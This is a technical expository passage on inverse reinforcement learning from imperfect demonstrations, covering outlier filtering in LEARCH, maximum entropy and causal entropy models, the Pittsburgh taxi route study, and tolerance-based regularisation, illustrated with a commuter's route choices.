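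The function learned with the long-range planner penalized obstacles too little, and the vehicle needed twice as many safety stops as with the handwritten function. When the demonstrated movements were replaced, the vehicle drove faster and turned less than with the handwritten function, with no statistically significant difference in safety stops. However, 3.0 stops per 100 legs is only about nine stops, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference in safety. The trial also did not compare corridor widths or kinds of weighting, and the evidence on those comes from recorded data.

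### Discarding moments that contradict the rest of a drive

Some errors are too large to smooth. Suppose a driver heads straight for a goal, discovers a dead end and turns back. LEARCH divides the drive into time steps and treats each as an example of what to plan with the information available at that point. Ideally it would use the driver's plan at each step, but recording plans continuously would be tedious and expensive, so it uses the path the driver went on to take. Just before the dead end came into view, the driver probably planned to go straight on, but the recorded path turns back for no reason visible at that point. Smoothing the path within a narrow corridor can't recover the original plan, because that plan lies outside the corridor.

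Silver and colleagues remove inconsistent moments before the main training. They fit a separate cost function to all the time steps of each demonstration, calculate the slack at each step, and discard the steps whose slack is a statistical outlier. They then train the final cost function on the remaining steps from all the demonstrations.

The preliminary cost function is made more flexible than the final one because a large slack can mean either that the driver was inconsistent or that the function was too simple to express a sensible preference. For example, a weighted sum may be unable to represent a driver who accepts bushes that are sparse or low but avoids those that are both dense and tall. A more flexible function can, so the slack on those steps falls and the filter keeps them. If even the flexible function can't fit a step, the driver probably treated similar terrain differently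 at other times.

*Perceptual Interpretation for Autonomous Navigation through Dynamic Imitation Learning* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2009) tested the filter on a single drive, where it removed about 10% of the time steps. Loss fell from 0.532 to 0.493 on the training drive and from 0.596 to 0.582 on a large held-out set. The paper calculated both training losses over only the steps that the filter kept, so the improvement did not come simply from leaving the hardest steps out of the score. The held-out result is still more informative, because a function that no longer has to fit the discarded steps should fit the remaining ones better. That held-out improvement was about 2%, from one drive, which is encouraging but not strong evidence.

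The filter detects contradictions within a drive, so it can miss mistakes that are consistent with the rest of the drive. If a driver makes the same mistake throughout, no step stands out. If the driver makes a mistake on a kind of ground that appears only once, a flexible function can fit the mistake by assigning that ground a low cost. The filter also can't detect that two drivers want different things, because it compares each step only with others from the same drive. Silver and colleagues assume that one person drives fairly consistently during one trip, arguing that learning from that person would otherwise make little sense.

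### When the discarded moment was right

A driver may also respond correctly to something the robot cannot perceive, such as a thin wire that its sensors miss. If the driver swerves around the wire, the swerve appears to be an outlier. A more flexible model would not help, because the sensor data do not distinguish the ground near the wire from the safe ground around it. A filter could likewise discard the commuter's school runs if the data do not show the reason for them.

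Silver and colleagues reply that filtering still helps in this case. The algorithm could not have learned the right lesson from the swerve with the existing sensors and planner, and trying to fit the swerve would have distorted the costs it assigned to ordinary ground. They recommend that an engineer inspect the few discarded steps and decide whether the robot needs a new capability, such as detecting wires.

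This is a good answer to the question of what to train on, but it is less convincing when combined with their other claim, that an inconsistent time step is unlikely to illustrate an important concept. Dangerous obstacles can be rare, and a single swerve may be the only evidence of one in hours of driving. Discarding that swerve keeps the cost function clean, but the robot will still drive into the obstacle unless someone looks at the discarded step and recognises why the driver swerved.

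## What does the maximum entropy principle make of imperfect behaviour?

The maximum entropy approach gives every possible path a probability that rises with the path's reward, so a poor path is unlikely but still possible. Slack variables and filters instead start from the idea that a demonstration should be the best path, then make allowances for the ones that aren't.

### Entropy and Jaynes's principle

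Entropy measures how uncertain a probability distribution leaves us about an outcome. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

With natural logarithms, entropy is 0 when one outcome is certain, 0.50 for an 80:20 split between two outcomes, and 0.69 for an even split, which is the maximum for two outcomes.

In *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (1957), the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed assigning probabilities from partial knowledge by choosing the distribution with the greatest entropy among all those that agree with the known facts. He described this distribution as "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". If we know only that a die has six faces, the rule gives each face a probability of 1/6. If we also learn that its average roll is 4.5, the rule shifts probability towards the high faces by just enough to produce that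 average. Other distributions have the same average, but they favour some faces in ways that the average does not justify.

### Matching averages leaves many behaviours open

In IRL, the known facts are the demonstrator's average feature counts. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed why these are worth matching. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, then

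average reward = w · (average feature counts).

Two behaviours with the same averages therefore earn the same average reward, whatever the weights w are, so a learner can match the demonstrator's performance without finding out what the demonstrator wants.

Their algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and repeats two steps. It first finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights. It stops when no weights give the demonstrator more than a tiny margin. It can then mix the policies it has found, choosing one at random at the start of each trip, so that the mixture's averages come close to the demonstrator's.

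One author drove in a highway simulator for two minutes in each of five styles. By matching averages, the algorithm imitated all five, reproducing bad driving as readily as good. In the "nice" style, the driver put avoiding collisions first, and the learned weight on collisions was −0.08. In the "nasty" style, the driver hit as many cars as possible, and the weight was +0.23.

The commuter's log has a motorway average of 0.8. Any positive weight on the motorway makes it the best choice every day, which gives an average of 1, and any negative weight gives an average of 0. Only a mixture of routes can match 0.8, and with two routes there is only one such mixture. But if the commuter can join the motorway at a north or a south slip road, and the only feature is still whether the trip uses the motorway, more than one mixture matches the log. For example, 80% north and 20% local matches it, as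 does 10% north, 70% south and 20% local.

Ziebart and colleagues pointed out that this ambiguity arises whenever the demonstrations are suboptimal, and that Abbeel and Ng had offered no way to resolve it. Ziebart's group used Jaynes's maximum entropy principle to choose among the mixtures.

### Deriving the distribution

Let P(y) be the probability of path y, f(y) its feature counts and f̄ the average counts in the demonstrations. The problem is to

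maximise −Σ P(y) log P(y),

subject to Σ P(y) f(y) = f̄ and Σ P(y) = 1.

The standard technique is to add each constraint to the objective with an adjustable multiplier. With a multiplier θ for each feature and μ for the total probability, the expression becomes

−Σ P(y) log P(y) + θ·(Σ P(y) f(y) − f̄) + μ(Σ P(y) − 1).

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each P(y) is zero:

−log P(y) − 1 + θ·f(y) + μ = 0.

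Solving for P(y) gives exp(θ·f(y)) times exp(μ − 1). The second factor is the same for every path, and its only job is to make the probabilities add up to 1. The result is

P(y) = exp(θ·f(y)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(y)) over all paths.

The multipliers θ weight the path's features as reward weights would, so θ·f(y) can serve as the path's reward. Paths with equal rewards have equal probabilities, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by e, or about 2.72.

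The derivation gives the form of the distribution but not the values of θ. Another standard method, maximum likelihood, supplies them by choosing the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is

L(θ) = θ·f̄ − log Z(θ),

and its gradient is

f̄ − Σ P(y) f(y),

the demonstrated feature counts minus the counts that the model expects. The gradient is zero exactly when the two agree, so maximising the likelihood and matching the averages give the same answer. If each action has a certain outcome, L has no false peaks, and the algorithm can start anywhere and climb. The update resembles the one in Maximum Margin Planning, but it compares the demonstrations with an average over all paths instead of a single best path.

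*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that the likelihood view also lets developers replace the weighted sum with a more flexible reward, such as a neural network. The argument from entropy and matched features then no longer applies, but the paper reports that the method still seems to work well in practice.

### Solving the ten trips

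With one feature, worth 1 for the motorway route and 0 for the local route, the model gives

P(motorway) = e^θ / (e^θ + 1).

Setting this to 0.8 gives e^θ = 4, so θ = ln 4, or about 1.39. If the learner starts at θ = 0, the motorway has a probability of 0.5, and the gradient of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 raises θ. At θ = 1 the probability is 0.73, and the gradient has fallen to 0.07.

Maximum entropy gives sensible solutions in the cases where the margin methods failed. With one local trip in a thousand, the hard constraint had no solution, but maximum entropy gives θ = ln 999, or about 6.9. When the commuter took the motorway on four mornings and two other routes on three mornings each, linear slack left all three routes tied. A maximum entropy model with a separate score for each route puts the motorway ahead by ln(4/3), or about 0.29.

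The developers still have to decide how the robot should use the result. If it draws its route from the learned distribution, it takes the motorway on 80% of days and copies the commuter's exceptions too. If it keeps only the reward and picks the best route, it takes the motorway every day.

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers only copying the distribution. If the commuter prefers local streets by one unit but takes the motorway out of habit, the commuter's average reward is −0.8, and a robot that copies the distribution gets the same. A robot that optimises the inferred reward gets −1, because it always takes the motorway. If the two local trips were the mistakes instead, optimising is better.

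Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, produced five suboptimal demonstrations of hovering a simulated helicopter by adding randomness to an optimal controller's actions, then learned a cost function from them. The best controller for the learned costs did better than the demonstrations when scored by the true costs. A controller based on Maximum Margin Planning did poorly, because no cost function made the demonstrated features optimal. The errors in the demonstrations were random by construction, and optimising for the learned costs should remove errors of that kind.

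### What the model ignores and what it keeps

For the commuter with two slip roads, the maximum entropy solution is 40% north, 40% south and 20% local. It stays the same even if the commuter used the north slip road on all eight motorway mornings, because no feature distinguishes north from south. The model gives equal probability to routes that differ only in ways the features do not measure. This is useful if the difference is noise in the GPS trace, but harmful if the difference is whether a child is in the car, because the school runs then look like random variation.

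The second slip road also changes the inferred weight. Two of the three routes now use the motorway, so a driver choosing at random would use it 67% of the time. A weight of ln 2, or about 0.69, is now enough to reach 80%, compared with 1.39 before. The log is the same in both cases, so the apparent strength of the commuter's preference depends partly on which alternatives the map contains.

The model reproduces the feature averages exactly, including any errors that contributed to them, though developers can relax the match when a short log makes the averages unreliable. Matching the averages can help with small inefficiencies. When a person crossed 110 cells of uniform grass instead of the necessary 100, the unbalanced margin method kept lowering the cost of grass. A maximum entropy model settles on a positive cost at which random variation makes the average path 110 cells long.

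But an exact match gives no protection against extreme values. Consider again the two mornings when a diversion would have made the motorway route five times as long and the commuter sensibly took local streets. In units of ten miles, the log's average motorway distance is 0.8. With a weight of zero the model expects

0.8 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.9,

so the gradient is negative, and the weight settles at about −0.07. The robot learns to avoid the motorway on ordinary days, just as it did with linear slack.

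### Choosing whole routes or single turns

A city has too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues calculate the expected feature counts in two passes over the map. The backward pass calculates Z for each junction, which is the combined weight of all the paths from that junction to the destination. It starts at the destination, where Z = 1. For each street, it multiplies exp(reward of the street) by the Z of the junction at the street's far end. The Z of a junction is the sum of these products over the streets that leave it, and the probability of taking a street is that street's share of the sum.

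The forward pass starts with a probability of 1 at the origin and spreads it along the streets in those proportions. Adding up the probability that reaches each street gives the expected number of visits, and multiplying these visits by the street's features gives the expected feature counts for the gradient.

In an example from Ziebart and colleagues, three equally good routes lead from A to B. Suppose one road from A goes straight to B (route 3) and another forks later into routes 1 and 2. The backward pass gives the forking road twice the weight of the direct one because it leads to two of the routes. A driver at A therefore takes the forking road with probability 2/3, and each route has probability 1/3.

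Some earlier methods applied the exponential rule to each turn separately, using the reward of the best route that follows it. The best routes along the two roads out of A are equally good, so each road gets 50%. Route 3 therefore gets 50%, while routes 1 and 2, which share the other road, get 25% each. The percentages change on the return trip, where the fork may come at a different point. This problem is called label bias, a term from research on labelling sequences such as sentences. It arises because these methods divide probability only among the routes leaving the same junction, so a route with many forks loses probability at each one.

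Label bias can give the best route a lower probability than a worse one. If route 1 is better than the others by 0.1, the turn-by-turn model gives it 28% and gives route 3 about 48%. The model of whole routes gives route 1 the highest probability, 36%, and the others 32% each. A learner that relies on the turn-by-turn model could therefore misread a driver who chooses well.

Whole-route models have their own weakness. If a map splits one road into two nearly identical paths, as with the two slip roads, the model counts both and predicts more traffic there. The turn-by-turn model is less sensitive to duplicates that appear after a fork.

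### The Pittsburgh taxi study

Ziebart and colleagues compared these approaches on the Pittsburgh taxi data in 2008. The drivers covered more than 100,000 miles in over 3,000 hours across 12 weeks, and the researchers divided the GPS traces into about 13,000 trips. They discarded the roughly 30% that were too short, cyclic or noisy. They trained the models on a fifth of the remainder and tested them on the other 7,403 trips, giving each model the start and destination of each trip.

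| Model | Route distance matched | Trips with at least 90% matched | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum Margin Planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Turn by turn, most probable route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Turn by turn, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum entropy model was best on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant. Its lead in matched distance was modest, at 3.5 percentage points over margin planning and about one point over the better turn-by-turn version. The gap in log-probability is more striking, because if the logarithms are natural, the maximum entropy model assigned a typical trip nearly three times the probability that the turn-by-turn model did.

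These results show how the principle handles moderate imperfections, but not the worst of the data, which the researchers had already removed by hand. They also limited the model to a class of reasonably good paths, partly for speed, which left out most circular routes. A recorded route may be circular because the driver was lost or looking for a fare, or because the GPS was faulty. The filter did not distinguish between these causes, and the model did not have to explain the excluded trips.

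A follow-up suggests that some of those imperfections were responses to traffic conditions that the first model left out. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues report in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* that a version that included the time of day, accidents, construction and congestion matched 82.6% of route distance. The score for the fastest route was almost unchanged, at 72.5%. The added context improved the match by nearly four points, slightly more than the original gain over margin planning.

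### When actions have uncertain outcomes

On a road map, turning left reliably puts the car on the street to the left. In many other tasks, the same action can lead to different states. The 2008 paper extended the model to such cases by multiplying each path's weight by the chance of its random events:

P(path) ∝ exp(θ·f(path)) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × P(s₃ | s₂, a₂) × …

Ziebart and colleagues presented this formula as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour. It can be badly wrong when the effect is large.

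Gleave and Toyer give an example with a safe path to a goal and a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in disaster. If the goal is worth 1 and the disaster −100, without discounting, the safe path has a weight of e, the lucky shortcut 0.5e and the unlucky shortcut 0.5e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is almost zero. The model therefore gives the safe path a probability of 2/3 and the lucky shortcut 1/3, with practically no disasters. Nobody could act this way, because half of all attempts at the shortcut fail.

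Making the disaster worse does not help, because its weight is already close to zero. The model always gives the shortcut a probability of at least 1/3, so it cannot explain a person who always takes the safe route unless some other feature separates the two routes. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey describe the flaw as letting the agent accept a penalty to ignore the true randomness of the world.

Their remedy is maximum causal entropy. Causal entropy adds up the uncertainty in each action given only the states and actions so far, because a person cannot base a choice on future events. It also leaves out the randomness of the environment. Ordinary entropy includes that randomness, and the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that the resulting "bonus entropy" can lead to a policy that favours unpredictable situations just because they are unpredictable.

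Maximising causal entropy with matched features leads to three equations:

Q(s, a) = θ·f(s, a) + the average of V(s′) over the possible next states s′,

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a) over the available actions a,

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

Q is the value of an action and V is the value of a state. An algorithm computes both by working backwards from the end of the task. The equations are the same as in ordinary planning, except that V(s) is a softened maximum, which depends on the Q of every action, instead of the largest Q.

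The two methods differ because the 2008 method exponentiates the rewards of the possible outcomes before averaging them, so one excellent outcome can outweigh a terrible one, while the causal method averages the rewards first. The shortcut is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−100) = −49.5, against 1 for the safe path, and its probability is about e⁻⁵⁰·⁵, effectively zero. If every outcome is certain, there is nothing to average and the two models are identical, as *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes. The correction therefore does not change the taxi results.

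Ziebart and colleagues also compared the causal model with the older kind on simulated pursuit-evasion games. Three agents moved around a four-by-four grid, and their attempted moves sometimes failed. The causal model predicted the agents' actions consistently better across six versions of the game.

Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, returned to the 2008 formula and gave it a firmer derivation. Let q(y) be the weight that the environment's random events alone give to path y. Instead of maximising entropy, they minimise the relative entropy

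Σ P(y) log [P(y) / q(y)],

which measures how far P departs from q, while still matching the feature averages. The solution is

P(y) ∝ q(y) exp(θ·f(y)),

the same formula that the original paper had reached by approximation.

This derivation shows which problem the formula solves exactly, but the formula still overestimates the chance of good luck. In the shortcut example, q gives success and failure equal weight, while the solution has almost no failures. The solution stays as close to the real odds as the rewards allow, but no policy could produce it. Predicting or controlling actions in a risky environment therefore still requires the causal version.

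Snoswell and colleagues also found that the published algorithms for the 2008 model only approximated its expected counts, which the original authors confirmed. Snoswell and colleagues' exact algorithm recovered rewards more accurately in experiments. So some errors that earlier users might have blamed on imperfect demonstrations could have come from the approximation.

### Caution or a theory of behaviour?

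The formula P(y) ∝ exp(θ·f(y)) has two interpretations. In the first, which is closest to Jaynes, the probabilities describe the observer's uncertainty. An even split between the slip roads means that the observer has no reason to favour either, and it implies nothing about whether the commuter chooses at random. Researchers still justify the method this way. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) describes the causal version as choosing the "least biased explanation" of the data.

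Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey support the cautious interpretation with a worst-case theorem. Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability to each action and receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability assigned to the action that occurs. An opponent may choose any behaviour with the known feature averages. The maximum causal entropy forecast has the smallest worst-case penalty.

With the two slip roads, a forecast of 40% north, 40% south and 20% local has an average penalty of 1.05 however the commuter divides the motorway trips. A forecast of 70% north, 10% south and 20% local has an average penalty of 2.16 if the commuter uses the south slip road for every motorway trip. The theorem needs no assumption about why people act as they do, but it does assume that the feature averages are correct. It concerns the quality of predictions, so it does not guarantee that θ represents what the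 person wants.

In the second interpretation, people really choose this way, taking better options more often but not always. This is a form of Boltzmann rationality, a model in which the probability of a choice grows exponentially with its reward. Gleave and Toyer describe the demonstrator as maximising reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, which lets the algorithm treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes. In *Reward Advancement*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2019) use the model to work out what incentives would move public transport passengers from one route to another.

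Their opening illustration has two routes with rewards of 4 and 1, and gives the better route a probability of 0.8 by splitting the choices 4:1, in proportion to reward. The exponential rule that they adopt later would give about 95%. The slip does not affect their theorems, but it shows that the model's numbers depend on how it assumes reward turns into choice. A weight of 1.39 measures the strength of the commuter's preference only if the commuter follows the exponential rule with the amount of randomness the model assumes, which the rationality coefficient controls.

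Ziebart, Maas and colleagues mention that behaviour may appear random either because the person knows things that the observer does not, or because the person's choices are inherently random. They assume that demonstrations may be suboptimal "at least for the features observed by the learner", which covers both errors and good reasons that are missing from the data.

The distinction matters when circumstances change. Suppose a toll worth 1 on the scale of θ is added to the motorway. If the commuter follows the exponential rule, the weight falls to 0.39 and the motorway's share drops from 80% to about 60%. If the two local trips were school runs and the commuter strongly prefers the motorway on other days, the share may not change at all. Both accounts fit the ten trips equally well, so the developers would need a log of trips made after the toll began, or a record of who was in the car, to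 tell them apart.

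## Can a maximum entropy model still fit noise?

A maximum entropy model can fit noise because it has to reproduce the average feature counts in the demonstrations, and those averages come from a limited number of trips. Suppose the commuter takes the motorway on 80% of days in the long run. Ten recorded trips have only about a 30% chance of including exactly eight by motorway, and an 11% chance of all being by motorway. If all ten are, the model can match the log only by giving the motorway an infinite weight.

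Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2007) describe the general problem in *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization*. The average of a feature in a sample almost never equals its true average, so even the true distribution violates the constraints the model has to meet.

The problem gets worse as developers add features. Suppose they add 20 yes-or-no features that do not influence the commuter, such as whether a route passes a bakery. In the long run, each is true of half the commuter's trips. In ten trips, each feature has an 11% chance of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2, so about two of the 20 will appear to matter as much as the motorway. If the map offers routes with every combination of features, exact matching gives each of those two a weight with a magnitude of at least 1.39.

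### Relaxing the match

The remedy is to let the model miss the recorded averages slightly. Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2004), in *Performance Guarantees for Regularized Maximum Entropy Density Estimation*, proved that this has the same effect as penalising large weights, and their 2007 paper extended the result to a wide family of penalties. The general problem is to choose the path probabilities P(y) that

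minimise Σ P(y) log [P(y)/q(y)] + U(average feature counts under P).

The first term is the relative entropy between P and a default distribution q, which the model would use if it had no data. When q gives every path the same probability, minimising this term is the same as maximising entropy. U is a convex function that penalises P for missing the recorded averages. If the penalty for any miss is infinite, the problem reduces to ordinary maximum entropy.

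To see what a milder price does, let uⱼ be the amount by which the model's average for feature j differs from the recorded average f̄ⱼ. For fixed values of u, the model must match f̄ + u exactly, and the smallest possible relative entropy is

max over θ of [θ·(f̄ + u) − log Z(θ)], where Z(θ) = Σ q(y) exp(θ·f(y)).

The full problem also minimises over u, with the price of the miss included:

min over u, max over θ of [θ·f̄ − log Z(θ) + θ·u + price(u)].

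The problem is convex, so swapping the minimum and the maximum doesn't change the answer. The misses then appear only in θ·u + price(u), which we can minimise one feature at a time.

In the first main case, each average may miss by up to a tolerance βⱼ at no cost, and may not miss by more. (This βⱼ is unrelated to the rationality coefficient β.) The smallest value of θⱼuⱼ is then −βⱼ|θⱼ|, and the problem becomes

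maximise θ·f̄ − log Z(θ) − Σ βⱼ|θⱼ|.

The last term is an ℓ1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the size of each weight. In the second case, a miss of uⱼ costs uⱼ²/(2α). The best miss is uⱼ = −αθⱼ, and the problem becomes

maximise θ·f̄ − log Z(θ) − (α/2) Σ θⱼ².

This is a squared ℓ2 penalty, the same kind that Maximum Margin Planning puts on its weights. In Bayesian terms, the ℓ1 and squared ℓ2 penalties both represent a prior belief that most weights are close to zero. The ℓ1 penalty corresponds to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, and the squared ℓ2 penalty corresponds to a normal distribution.

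The idea appeared in IRL as early as 2008, when Ziebart and colleagues noted that they had only sample averages and that allowing for bounded errors in them would add an ℓ1 penalty. In their taxi experiments, they relied on an optimisation method that has a similar effect on the weights.

### The ten trips with a tolerance

With eight motorway trips out of ten, the standard error of the motorway average is √(0.8 × 0.2/10), or about 0.13, so a tolerance of 0.1 is a modest allowance for chance. The maximum entropy fit is as close to an even split as the tolerance permits. The fitted motorway probability therefore falls from 0.8 to 0.7, and the weight falls from 1.39 to ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85.

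With the squared penalty and α = 0.1, the weight solves

0.8 − e^θ/(e^θ + 1) = 0.1θ,

which gives θ ≈ 0.90 and a probability of about 0.71. The two penalties nearly agree here, but they differ more for other logs:

| Motorway trips out of ten | Weight with exact match | Weight with tolerance 0.1 | Weight with squared penalty, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 1.39 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
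| 10 | infinite | 2.20 | 1.63 |

Six trips out of ten is within 0.1 of an even split, so the tolerance removes the motorway preference, while the squared penalty only shrinks it. The tolerance is useful when there are many features because it gives most of the irrelevant ones a weight of exactly zero.

A tolerance also helps in the example of the long motorway diversion. Exact matching led the robot to infer a slight dislike of motorways, because the recorded average was 0.1 below what a model with zero weight predicts. A tolerance of one standard error, 0.13, is larger than that gap, so the weight becomes zero. The robot no longer infers that the commuter dislikes motorways, but it still does not learn that the commuter likes them.

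As with linear and squared slack, the choice can decide whether a robot pays a toll. If the toll is equivalent to 1 on the scale of θ, the robot pays it with a weight of 1.39 but not with a weight of 0.85. After ten trips, neither decision is clearly right.

### How wide should the tolerance be?

Dudík and colleagues give a guarantee that connects the tolerance to the number of trips. Log loss is the average of −log P(y) over new trips, so a lower value means better predictions. Let there be n features with values between 0 and 1, and m independent trips. Set every tolerance to

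β = √(ln(2n/δ) / (2m)).

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted weights θ̂ satisfy

loss(θ̂) ≤ loss(θ*) + ‖θ*‖₁ √(2 ln(2n/δ) / m)

for any other weights θ*, including the best ones. Here ‖θ*‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights. The excess loss is thus of order ‖θ*‖₁√(ln n / m).

The tolerance is wide enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every recorded average lies within β of its true value. When that happens, the loss on the recorded trips and the expected loss on new trips differ by at most β‖θ‖₁ for any weights θ, apart from a constant that cancels. It follows that

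new loss(θ̂) ≤ recorded loss(θ̂) + β‖θ̂‖₁
≤ recorded loss(θ*) + β‖θ*‖₁
≤ new loss(θ*) + 2β‖θ*‖₁.

The middle step holds because θ̂ minimises the recorded loss plus the penalty.

The tolerance depends much less on the number of features than on the number of trips. With 22 features, 1,000 trips and δ = 0.05, the tolerance is 0.058. With 22,000 features, it rises only to 0.083. To halve the tolerance, developers need four times as many trips. The result also favours the ℓ1 penalty when only a few of many features matter, because the corresponding guarantee for an ℓ2 penalty can grow with √n instead of √(ln n). Dudík and colleagues caution that ℓ2 penalties may do better in practice than their guarantee suggests.

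For small samples the formula is too cautious to use directly. With one feature and ten trips it gives a tolerance of 0.43, which would erase the commuter's preference altogether. Dudík and colleagues therefore prove a second version in which the tolerance depends on how much each feature varies, and in their experiments they use the simpler rule

βⱼ = β₀ × (standard deviation of feature j in the sample) / √m,

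with a single constant β₀ for all features. At β₀ = 1 the tolerance is one standard error. The simple rule fails if all ten trips use the motorway, because the sample then shows no variation, the tolerance is zero and the weight is infinite again. The proved version adds a small amount to the variance, which prevents this.

One test of the rule used sightings of four North American bird species, with between 198 and 1,850 records each. The model estimated where each species could live from seven variables, such as rainfall and elevation. In one version, each feature indicated whether a variable exceeded a threshold, with up to 58,064 thresholds per variable. Exact matching would have put all the probability on the values in the sample. With β₀ = 0.01, the fitted curves for one species still had many peaks around single sightings, and with β₀ = 1 those peaks disappeared. For these features,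 held-out loss was consistently lowest near β₀ = 1 across the species, especially with larger samples. With a few dozen simpler features, the best value varied and the penalty mattered less as the data grew. One standard error (β₀ = 1) is a reasonable starting point for a large set of yes-or-no features, though this evidence comes from bird sightings rather than human demonstrations.

The guarantee also requires independent samples. One trip may produce hundreds of GPS points, but they all reflect the same choice of route, so m should be the number of trips. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) analyses a single long recording instead. Its bounds divide the number of observations by the time the process takes to become nearly independent of its starting point.

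Predictions can improve faster than the 2007 bound implies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when rewards are weighted sums of features, the excess log loss falls in proportion to 1/m instead of 1/√m. Intuitively, the loss is nearly flat around the best weights, so small errors in the weights increase it very little. If chance lowers the commuter's motorway share by one standard error in a ten-trip log, from 0.80 to 0.67, matching that share exactly adds about 0.04 to the log loss. With 40 trips, the standard error is half as large and the extra loss is about 0.01.

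### Tolerance, randomness and richness

Developers can make a maximum entropy model less sensitive to odd demonstrations by widening the tolerance on the averages, assuming that the demonstrator chooses more randomly, or restricting the rewards that the model can express. These three methods are easy to confuse, partly because the letter β has different meanings in different papers. It stands for the tolerance in Dudík and colleagues' work, the assumed randomness in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's, and the smoothness of a function in Belomestny and colleagues'.

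| Setting | What it describes | Effect on the ten trips |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | Possible error in the recorded averages | A tolerance of 0.1 lowers the fitted motorway share to 0.7 |
| Assumed randomness | How often the commuter takes a worse route | Doubling it leaves the share at 0.8 and doubles the inferred reward to 2.77 |
| Richness of the reward class | Which differences between trips can affect the reward | A school-run feature can explain the two local trips, and a feature for each date can explain any ten trips |

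The second row follows from a more general form of the model, P(y) ∝ exp(reward(y)/T), where the temperature T is the reciprocal of the rationality coefficient. With exact matching, the reward difference divided by T must equal 1.39, so a larger T requires a larger reward difference and leaves the predictions unchanged. Assuming more randomness therefore changes how strong the developers conclude the preference is, but the model can still fit noise.

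The settings do interact once there is a penalty. If the developers keep a penalty of 0.1 per unit of reward and double T, the reward needed for any given share doubles, and so does its penalty. The effective tolerance becomes 0.2, and the fitted share drops to 0.6. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, make the related point that rescaling all the allowed costs has the same effect as changing the strength of the entropy term.

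The tolerance should shrink as the log grows, because the averages become more reliable. The assumed randomness should not automatically shrink with it, since recording a commuter for longer does not make the commuter more consistent. A larger log can support a richer reward class, but the choice of class also depends on which reasons for acting the developers expect to find.

Modern methods often include all three. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a method with a class of allowed rewards, a penalty on the square of the reward and another penalty on policies that stray from a reference policy. If the reference policy chooses at random, the second penalty becomes a preference for high entropy. Researchers call both penalties "regularisation", but the first limits the learned reward, while the second in that case encourages random behaviour.

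### When the reward is a neural network

If a neural network computes the reward directly from the state and action, developers don't need to list features, but they also no longer have a list of feature averages on which to set tolerances. Ho and Ermon consider the extreme case, where the cost can be any function of states and actions, and observe that IRL can then easily overfit a finite dataset.

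Their analysis uses the occupancy measure, which is how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. With no penalty on the cost function, the learned policy matches the demonstrator's occupancy measure exactly. In a large environment, a finite set of demonstrations leaves out most states and actions, so a policy that matches it exactly never visits those states or takes those actions. For example, a robot trained this way would avoid every street missing from the commuter's log.

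Ho and Ermon extend the duality between penalties and tolerances to this setting by showing that any convex penalty on the cost function corresponds to a particular way of measuring the mismatch between the two occupancy measures. For example, limiting costs to weighted sums of features with bounded weights gives approximate feature matching. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses such a bound on the reward class to limit the error from a finite sample. But a class that is too narrow may not contain any cost that explains the demonstrations, so the policy can match all the chosen features and still behave differently from the person.

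Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon derived from this analysis, trains two networks against each other. A discriminator learns to distinguish the demonstrator's states and actions from the policy's, and the policy receives reward for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. The discriminator can use any difference between the demonstrator's behaviour and the policy's, even one unrelated to the task.

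Belomestny and colleagues calculate how much data a flexible reward can require. They assume that the function giving the long-run value of each action is smooth but otherwise unrestricted, and they estimate it with neural networks. Apart from logarithmic factors, the squared error in the recovered reward falls as

N^(−2s/(2s + d)),

where N is the number of observations, s measures smoothness and d is the number of dimensions of the state. With s = 2 and two dimensions, halving the error takes about 2.8 times as much data. With 20 dimensions it takes 64 times as much. They also prove a lower bound of the same order, so no cleverer estimator can do better across the whole class. Developers can avoid this cost only by assuming more about the reward.

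Better optimisation does not prevent a model from fitting noise. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* that their algorithm can find the best-fitting (maximum likelihood) reward for certain very wide networks. Finding this reward matters for reliable training, but when there are few demonstrations, it may also fit the noise in them.

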